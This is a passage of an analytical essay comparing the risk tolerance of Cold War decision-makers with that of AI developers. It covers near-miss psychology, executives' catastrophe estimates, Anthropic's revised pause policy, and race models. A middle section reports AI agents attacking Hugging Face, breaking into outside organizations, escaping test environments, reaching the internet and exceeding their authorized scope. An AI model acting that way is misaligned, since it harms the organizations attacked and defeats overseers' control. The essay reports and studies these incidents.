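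The argument for an anthropic shadow is stronger if the universe has many inhabited planets. Some observers would then exist however dangerous planets are, much as somebody usually wins a lottery. But according to the same essay, the argument works only if we treat ourselves as a random sample of observers at our stage of their planet's history. If we include observers who lived earlier or later, surviving planets contribute more of them, and survival is again evidence about the risk. There is no obvious reason to choose the narrower group, and no clear way to define "the same stage" on other worlds. Bostrom has argued that such conclusions deserve scientific respect only if they don't depend heavily on this kind of choice.

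Thomas's reply also depends on a disputed premise, that we should match our confidence in an event to its known probability once we know who we are. Other philosophers think we should do so from an imagined starting point where we do not yet know who we are. The two methods can give different answers when an event affects how many people will ever live. Thomas thinks his choice better fits ordinary reasoning about coins and dice, but admits that it is controversial.

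Luck may also have left us fragile, a possibility explored in the essay *A pin and a balloon*. A discussion of the essay contrasts a tank that enemy fire has missed in a dozen battles with an aircraft that is still flying but has too many holes to land. Both have been lucky, but only the aircraft is now in worse condition. Nuclear forces could resemble either one. A false alarm that engineers trace to a faulty chip leaves the system safer if they replace the chip, and more dangerous if officers conclude that alarms don't matter. We can find out which happened only by examining the engineering and the officers' habits, not from a general argument about observers.

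Whatever philosophers decide about extinction, the shadow has little to do with nuclear war, because such a war would probably leave many survivors. If the chance of war were 50 per cent and humanity had a 99 per cent chance of surviving one, then by the formula 49.7 per cent of surviving histories would contain a war, almost the same as the true 50 per cent. The LessWrong essay credits Michael Vassar with a related point. If nuclear wars were common and usually left survivors who rebuilt, we should expect to find traces of one in our past.

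Some people answer that a war would leave fewer people to ask the question. If it killed 60 per cent of humanity, and we weighted each history by the number of people left in it, an even chance of war would look like 29 per cent (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)). That is a noticeable distortion, but it relies on the same reasoning as the original anthropic shadow, and Thomas's objection applies to it equally. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence that the yearly risk was not enormous, though how low it was has to be calculated.

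### Ten crises and 77 years

In the *Rationally Speaking* podcast episode *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), the host, Julia Galef, told Toby Ord that she would have given many of the near misses about a 25 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. She doubted these estimates because, taken together, they made the absence of war look very surprising. Ord agreed that such estimates could easily go wrong and said that very little had been written about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcome we know.

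If ten crises each carried an independent 25 per cent risk, the chance of getting through all of them was

0.75¹⁰ = 5.6 per cent

If the risk of war was 25 per cent per crisis, the world was very lucky to avoid it. But the absence of war is weaker evidence against that figure than it may seem. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result, or a more extreme one, a probability below 5 per cent. A 25 per cent risk per crisis gives peace a probability of 5.6 per cent, just above that threshold. A risk of 6.7 per cent per crisis would have made peace as likely as war. Someone who initially thought 25 per cent and 5 per cent equally plausible should now give the higher figure a probability of about 9 per cent.

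The calculation also assumes that the crises were independent. Suppose instead that there was a 25 per cent chance that the system of warnings and commands was so bad that any crisis would lead to war, and a 75 per cent chance that it was so good that none would. Each crisis, considered alone, would carry a 25 per cent risk of war. Yet the chance of surviving all ten would be 75 per cent, because a system that got through the first crisis would get through the rest. Real crises must lie somewhere between independence and this complete dependence, since they shared procedures and some officials but each had its own dangers.

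Deciding what counts as a crisis is also hard. Hellman notes that a cooling pump in a power station either works or has failed, whereas the crises that might lead to nuclear war vary continuously in severity. The blockade of Cuba and a computer fault that officers dismissed within minutes should not each be counted as a 25 per cent chance of war in the same calculation. Much of the disagreement about luck is about which events deserve a high probability.

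Newly declassified near misses should not by themselves make anyone much more confident that the total risk was high, because the world still avoided war. If historians found another twenty crises as serious as the first ten, a 25 per cent risk in each of the thirty would have given the world only about one chance in 5,600 of avoiding war. It would then be much more reasonable to conclude that the typical crisis was less dangerous than it looked. The discovery would show that leaders came close to war more often, but also that they or their safeguards prevented it more often.

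Counting years instead of crises avoids the need to define a crisis. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so by 2026 the world had gone 77 years with at least two nuclear powers and no nuclear exchange. The probability of such a run depends on the yearly risk of an exchange.

| Yearly risk of a nuclear exchange | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
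| 2% | 21% |
| 3.8% | 5% |

If the yearly risk of a nuclear exchange had been constant and above about 3.8 per cent, a peace of 77 years would have had less than a 5 per cent chance, so 3.8 per cent is the upper bound on the risk at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is weak, because a yearly risk just below it would still make a nuclear exchange in the next century about 98 per cent likely. The long peace rules out the highest estimates, but 77 years is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. The risk has also varied, and was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in most other months.

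*The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of research on nuclear crises, warns that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. The arithmetic supports the warning, because 77 years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising even at a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

### From the risk to the people who ran it

A long peace is evidence about how dangerous the Cold War was. It can also be evidence about the leaders of the time, but weaker evidence than people might hope. The following example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen for simplicity.

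Suppose that leaders are either cautious or reckless. Cautious leaders run a 1 per cent risk of war in each crisis, and reckless ones run a 20 per cent risk. Before any crisis, we think a particular group of leaders is equally likely to be either. Cautious leaders would get through ten crises 90.4 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰), and reckless ones 10.7 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the group does get through ten, the probability that it is reckless falls from 50 per cent to

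0.107 ÷ (0.107 + 0.904) = about 11 per cent

That conclusion applies to the leaders who came through the crises. A new group has no such record, so the probability that it is reckless returns to 50 per cent unless we have some reason to think it resembles the old one. Suppose there is an even chance that the two groups are of the same type for some shared reason, such as similar training or institutions, and that their types are otherwise unrelated. The probability that the new group is reckless is then about 30 per cent, halfway between the old group's 11 per cent and the original 50. Stronger evidence that the groups are alike would bring the estimate closer to 11 per cent.

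Newer nuclear powers may not behave as the United States and the Soviet Union did. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that many of their leaders head personal regimes, in which institutions and public opinion restrain them less. Overconfidence and other biases therefore affect these leaders' decisions more. Decades of restraint in Washington and Moscow are weak evidence of how such a leader would behave.

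The example also treats each crisis as if one side controlled its outcome. But a reckless leader can survive several crises because the opponent backs down or a junior officer makes a good decision. Kennedy, Khrushchev and many people below them all helped keep the peace in 1962.

The hardest problem in judging leaders' tolerance for risk from outcomes is that outcomes depend on the actual risk, while tolerance depends on the risk leaders believed they were running. Kennedy thought the odds of war over Cuba were between one in three and even. The peaceful outcome gives us some reason to think he overestimated the danger, but no reason to think he was less willing to run it. If he believed those odds when he made his decisions, he tolerated them, even if the true risk was one in a hundred. Conversely, cautious leaders who believe they are running a 1 per cent risk may be running one of 20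 per cent because nobody has told them about a submarine's nuclear torpedo. We therefore need leaders' own estimates to judge their tolerance, and cannot infer it from a run of good outcomes.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Leaders and their officials also often misinterpret near misses. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organizations find it hard to learn from failures averted by chance, because managers count them as successes and so feel safer.

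In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was likely. They all knew the chance that a storm would wreck the rover's wheels, but only one group was told about past near misses, in which the rover had driven through storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the other group.

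In another experiment, people assessed a manager who had skipped a safety review before launching a spacecraft. They rated the manager about as highly when only a lucky alignment with the Sun saved the craft from a design flaw as when the mission succeeded without trouble.

These findings are consistent with the arithmetic, which treats survival as evidence of lower risk. How much survival should change an estimate depends on what people already know. The participants in the rover experiment were told the probability of failure, so a few lucky storms gave them little reason to revise it. Nobody has a reliable probability for nuclear war, so decades without such a war should influence our estimate. The mistake is to give one or two good outcomes too much weight, since a 20 per cent risk still produces a success four times out of five.

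Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) quotes Dillon summarizing the attitude as "It worked, so let's do it again." Tinsley adds that people like to attribute past events to what they controlled rather than to chance.

A near miss can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined reactions to hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People tend to become complacent when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but are more likely to take precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA article for workplace-safety specialists, calls these the "resilient" and "vulnerable" readings. It says that most people find near misses reassuring until something bad happens, and that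 few people other than safety professionals routinely treat them as warnings.

How people interpret a near miss depends partly on their own tendencies. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures how inclined someone is to see near misses as alarming or reassuring. People's scores helped predict how they would respond to a near miss in an imagined disaster, so the same accident report might alarm one official and reassure another. However, none of these experiments involved national leaders or the possible end of civilization, and people facing far greater stakes might think harder about the role of luck.

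Both readings appear in the history of nuclear weapons. Parker Jones took the vulnerable reading of the Goldsboro accident. Officials who later put off safety improvements, partly because no weapon had exploded by accident, applied the resilient reading to a whole stockpile. Jones's approach was more useful because he asked how many safeguards had failed and how reliable the remaining one was. Investigators can ask the same about any near miss without knowing the overall odds. By that test, Goldsboro was a closer call than the faulty-chip alarm of June 1980, because only one switch was left at Goldsboro and several checks still worked during the alarm.

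## What AI developers have said and done about global risk

The heads of AI companies have talked about catastrophe more openly than Cold War leaders did. In 2026, two of these companies halted some of their work after their systems broke into other organizations.

### The odds they have given

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known figure for the risk from AI. In October 2023 he told the podcast host Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization might be 10 to 25 per cent. His estimate included misuse by people and governments, conflicts that AI might provoke, and failures of the systems themselves. At an Axios event in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

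Journalists have attached these figures to different outcomes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, describes 10 to 25 per cent as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Basir (2026), in *Can AI cause human extinction?*, applies the 25 per cent to "extreme negative impacts", which is closer to what Amodei said. Amodei's range includes global catastrophes that most people might survive, so his figure for extinction alone is presumably lower. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, he also wrote that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

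At a conference in March 2024, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent, and added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. With eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths. That probability is also more than 30,000 times the limit Arthur Compton reportedly set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

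Other leaders have avoided numbers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in January 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", but did not say how likely it was. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in July 2025 that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible, but that a number would imply more precision than anyone has. His colleague Lila Ibrahim said something similar in August 2026, calling the risk "not zero" and the estimates "just guessing", according to Basir.

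The most exact statement came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). In September 2026 he wrote that he personally put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure was not the company's official estimate and that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

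Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and had just resigned from Anthropic, claimed that executives express more fear in private than they do to the press. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood, but they are locked in a race". If he is right, executives' public risk estimates may be too low, but outsiders can't check what he heard.

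### From an estimate to a tolerance

Most heads of AI companies believe that others would go on building AI without them. If one of them sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and continues, this does not necessarily show an enormous tolerance for risk, as it would if the risk existed only because of that person's decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if they stay in the race and 22 per cent if they leave, because less careful rivals would then be in front. They believe they make the world safer by staying, even if they would never have started the race. But the leaders of every other company can reason the same way. Suppose also that the risk would fall to 2 per cent if all the companies stopped together. By continuing, they jointly run a 20 per cent risk that none of them feels responsible for.

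To infer a person's tolerance for risk from their estimate of it, we would need to know what they expect to happen if their company stops. That belief is hard to test, and it is convenient for people whose wealth depends on continuing. Musk's remark is closer to a statement of tolerance because he weighed the harm against the benefit, but he was talking about the arrival of AI in general, not a decision at xAI.

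The statements show that developers recognize the risk. Anthropic acknowledged it in October 2026 in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Nolan reports that the company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

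Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But it is strong evidence that the company knows such a catastrophe is possible, whereas Castle Bravo's designers did not foresee the size of its explosion. David Hsu, a management professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said the company was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

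### No published limit

No leading AI company appears to have published the highest probability of global catastrophe it would accept. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, comes close in places. It recommends that developers of very capable models make a "strong argument" that those models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, with the aim of keeping such risks "reliably low", but it doesn't specify how strong the argument must be or how low the risks must be.

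One reason is that nobody knows how to calculate the odds. Anthropic (2026) used biological weapons as an example when explaining the latest version of the policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, which means the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low but doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

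A limit on risk can be useful before anyone can measure the risk. Carl Walske's limits on accidental nuclear explosions, for example, helped engineers design safer bombs. AI Impacts cites Adrian Kent's advice that scientists should agree on acceptable risk bounds well before a hazardous experiment, and should involve experts who have no stake in it. At AI companies, by contrast, the companies' own executives decide for each model whether the argument for its safety is good enough.

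According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark urged AI companies in May 2025 to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control, and he put it at 90 per cent. A company that published its own estimate would still have to say what figure would make it stop.

In 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that his personal limit might be as high as a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe if the reward was learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that this amounts to about 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's limit is more than 6,000 times Compton's, even though Compton, unlike Aaronson, was trying to build a weapon before Nazi Germany did.

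### What Anthropic changed about pausing

When a company sets no numerical limit on risk, the clearest sign of how much it will tolerate is a promise to stop under stated conditions. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its policy, which listed the safeguards needed at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with those safeguards.

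Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on what rivals do. The new promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
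| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

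The last row is not on Anthropic's list, but it follows from the others. It describes the situation that people who cite the nuclear arms race fear most.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the least careful company would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In February it said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also blamed the difficulty of proving that a model is dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. For instance, the RAND Corporation had found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

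Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company was replacing hard commitments with arguments that it found reasonable.

Anthropic's reasoning holds if a pause would change only who was in the lead. It is weaker if a pause by a leading company would alarm governments or shame rivals into following, or if Anthropic's own progress is part of what drives those rivals. Anthropic had once hoped its example would influence others, and it reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Either way, the change shows that Anthropic was unwilling to stop alone, and its promise is now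 weakest when competition is most intense.

The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must say when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models make its own contribution to that risk small. If it goes ahead largely because others would anyway, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. Neither the Manhattan Project nor NASA told the public nearly as much about how it judged a possible global catastrophe.

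### The call for a slower pace

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

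He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

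Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. That step reduces its privacy and may embarrass it, but does not require it to slow down. Amodei made slowing down conditional on coordination, which is consistent with the February policy.

Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. He thought the companies could begin without waiting for new legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the use of independent evaluators but warned against letting a few companies control the technology. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole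 plan.

Sceptics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company can gain from rules that preserve the current ranking, and Amodei wrote that developers could coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage. His call for coordinated pacing is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would give up its position for safety, although he may well be sincere.

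Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alex Zhao had predicted in July that rivalry with China would be harder to manage than rivalry among American companies, and the first reactions supported that prediction.

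On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. These measures could help outsiders learn what a company is doing, but they don't limit how quickly it may advance or how much risk it may take.

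### The pauses of 2026

Developers had held back some work before Amodei's essay. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model got out of its test environment. Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into outside organizations during tests. OpenAI paused again in September. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

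| Developer | Trigger | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | About two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August, by OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models had broken into three organizations | External cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
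| OpenAI, September | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests | A public release planned for October | No new date when the news broke |

OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first did not stop it from releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in early September. Before ending the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that some of these agents reached the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses the agents found, and it resumed training on 1 October.

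METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

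### Local harm or a warning of something larger

Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal. The breaches at Anthropic also affected particular organizations, so the harm that led to these pauses was local. A company with no concern for humanity's future would still have had good reasons to stop, because its victims could sue, its customers could leave and regulators could intervene.

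This makes the pauses weak evidence about tolerance of global risk. Suppose a company indifferent to global catastrophe would pause after such a breach 80 per cent of the time, and a company determined to avoid one would pause 95 per cent of the time. If we initially thought the two types equally likely, a pause should raise our probability that the company is the more careful type only from 50 to 54 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). These figures are invented, but the change will be small whenever both types would probably pause.

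Amodei treated the attack, a local incident, as evidence about a global danger. He argued that a group of agents with the same flaws and greater abilities "could have caused catastrophic damage". He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse would follow as AI improved. The internet takeover would affect most countries but would not be a global catastrophe. He urged every leading developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

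Some of OpenAI's conduct fits this reading. The company delayed its largest planned training run, which was a precaution against what the next system might do, since an untrained model cannot have harmed anyone. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release. Altman wrote in September that the need to pace development had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

The steps OpenAI took before it restarted training are less clear evidence of either motive. It blocked internet access, repaired software, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down. Those measures protect other organizations from the present models and would also help contain a more dangerous one. They do much less to change what a model tries to do, and Hubinger said researchers had no plan to solve that problem for far more capable systems.

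OpenAI and Anthropic gave no odds of a global catastrophe when they paused or when they resumed, so we can't infer from the pauses the most risk they would accept. OpenAI's leaders were being more careful than Compton if they thought on 1 October that further training carried a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but if they put the chance at one in a hundred, they accepted a risk more than 3,000 times his limit.

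## What the cases can predict about AI developers

AI developers' own conduct does not show how much risk they would accept, so people who fear the worst look to the Cold War for an answer. Critics of the analogy argue that most Cold War risks were limited in scale, and that tolerating small harms does not show a willingness to tolerate large ones. Both premises are partly right.

### The cases side by side

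| Case | Whom could the worst outcome have harmed? | What did the deciders know? | What odds or limit did they state? | Whom did they tell? | What did they give up for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from Trinity and Castle Bravo | A region | Fallout might reach people, but Bravo's planners misunderstood how | None on record for harming residents | Residents heard little or nothing | Some time waiting for good winds |
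| Nuclear weapons accidents | A region, unless one started a war | Crashes and faulty switches could set off a bomb | 1 in 100,000 per year for the largest bombs (a 1955 staff proposal) | The public heard that the chance was practically nil | Little until 1968, then airborne alert |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Everyone | By 1945 the theorists thought they had ruled it out | Three in a million, reportedly | A few officials | Nothing beyond the effort of checking |
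| Apollo 11 quarantine | Everyone, if dangerous lunar microbes existed | Lunar life was unlikely, but the quarantine would probably leak | One in 100 million, then one in a billion; no limit | The public heard about the danger but not the leaks | Money, but not the launch date |
| Soviet smallpox weapons | People in many countries | The disease was contagious and often fatal | None known | Nobody outside a secret programme | Very little |
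| Nuclear alert and war plans | A large share of humanity | Warning systems failed, and a war would kill hundreds of millions | Between one in three and even for war over Cuba; no limit | Much of it stayed secret | Some weapons and options, but not high alert |
| AI developers, 2023 to 2026 | Everyone | Many of their leaders say a catastrophe is possible | 10 to 25 per cent from one chief executive; no limit | The public and investors | A few weeks of training and one planned release |

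Critics are right that most of the accidents were local or regional. Nuclear alert is the clear exception. American leaders knowingly risked global catastrophe for decades, although they expected many people to survive a war.

The ignition question and the lunar quarantine involved possible harm to everyone, but the people in charge thought such harm very unlikely. These cases show that people will run a risk to the whole world if they believe it is small enough. Nobody in the table before the AI developers knowingly ran a large risk of human extinction.

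The stated odds do not fall steadily as the harm grows. Arthur Compton's reported limit on the odds of ending the world was only about three times stricter than the Army's annual limit for its largest bombs. President Kennedy's lowest estimate of the odds of war over Cuba was more than 100,000 times Compton's limit. So the size of the harm cannot be the only thing that determines how much risk people accept. Kennedy had decided that he could not leave Soviet missiles in Cuba, so he also saw harm in avoiding the risk.

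### How tolerance changes with the size of the harm

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, can include what a developer loses by waiting. In the model, the developer can either go ahead with a dangerous AI system now or wait.

- Going ahead causes a catastrophe with probability p.
- If the developer waits, a rival goes ahead with probability r.
- The rival's system then causes a catastrophe with probability q. If it doesn't, the rival wins the race.
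- The developer loses D in a catastrophe and L if the rival wins. Every other outcome counts as no loss.

The expected loss from going ahead is pD. The expected loss from waiting is r[qD + (1 − q)L]. The developer therefore prefers to go ahead when

p < r[q + (1 − q)L/D]

The right-hand side is the developer's risk tolerance. The following limits assume an even chance that the rival goes ahead (r = 0.5).

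| How much worse a catastrophe is than losing (D/L) | Limit if the rival's system is safe (q = 0) | Limit if it carries a 1% risk | Limit if it carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.05% | 0.55% | 5% |

If the rival's system is safe, the limit falls in proportion to the harm, as the critics would expect. The Army's limits for accidental explosions roughly followed this pattern. Its calculation did not include a rival, because grounding American bombers would not have led to an accidental Soviet bombing of North Carolina.

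If the developer expects the rival's system to carry a 10 per cent risk, making the catastrophe a hundred times worse only cuts the limit from 9.5 to about 5 per cent. The limit can never fall below r × q, because waiting still leaves the developer exposed to the rival's catastrophe. A developer who believes its rival is reckless can therefore care deeply about humanity and still accept a 5 per cent chance of destroying it.

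Such beliefs can also reinforce each other. Suppose two developers each hold the beliefs in the last column, and each then sees the other preparing to launch. If both now treat the other's launch as certain (r = 1), each will accept a risk of at least 10 per cent. If both launch at a 10 per cent risk and the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²), although both would have preferred that neither launched.

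Compton's reported limit was very strict by comparison. If he thought there was an even chance of a German bomb and no danger that it would ignite the air, his limit of three in a million implies that he considered the end of the world about 170,000 times worse than a Nazi victory (0.5 ÷ 0.000003). That fits his reported remark that Nazi slavery would have been better. Once Germany surrendered, r was zero for that rival, so fear of losing to it could no longer justify any risk.

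The model counts avoiding defeat as the only benefit of going ahead. Any other profit would raise the limit. The model also treats r as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and so is not in a country's own interest. If a developer's restraint would make its rival hold back too, both r and the limit are lower than they look.

### What the race models add

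In fuller models, the rivals also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level.

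The model measures *enmity*, e, by how bad it is to lose to another team compared with suffering a disaster, so it is the same as L/D. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. Suppose μ is 1. If two teams think losing is as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and with five such teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams think losing is only half as bad, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

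In this model, a worse catastrophe makes everyone more careful, which supports the critics' second premise. But the model gives all the teams the same enmity, so as a disaster becomes worse relative to losing, the rivals also become more careful, and q falls along with L/D. In the simple model, the limits stay high because a team believes its rival does not share its fear of disaster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses the same measure of enmity in a race with many rounds. In each round, two states can deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Higher enmity never makes a disaster less likely. A state that is behind holds back if it is only moderately hostile, or if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners. If it is very hostile and has a real chance of winning, it cuts corners, but may become more careful if it catches up.

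Making the technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they use safer versions or wait. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the overall risk, because both states would start deploying their most powerful version.

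The Cold War cases are hard to use as a test of the finding about laggards. The United States was ahead during the bomber flights of the 1960s and by the time of Apollo 11, yet it took serious risks in both. But historians have seen far more American documents than Soviet ones, so they may know less about the risks the laggard took.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also assumes that a disaster is worse than losing, which some people in the Cold War denied. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning similar to the old slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. In the simple model, with a safe rival and r at 0.5, someone who thought defeat twice as bad as catastrophe would accept any risk short of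 certainty. Compton's remark about Nazi slavery treats catastrophe as worse than defeat, so the period offers precedents for both attitudes.

Two recent models give different results on whether the size of a shared catastrophe restrains anyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control of AI would be bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they think it would be moderately bad, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. When the states are nearly tied and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race.

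*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a winner-takes-all race is under way. Each player suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. The simple model gives the same result if the rival is certain to go ahead (r = 1) with an equally dangerous system (q = p). Waiting then provides no protection, and the developer prefers to go ahead unless catastrophe is certain.

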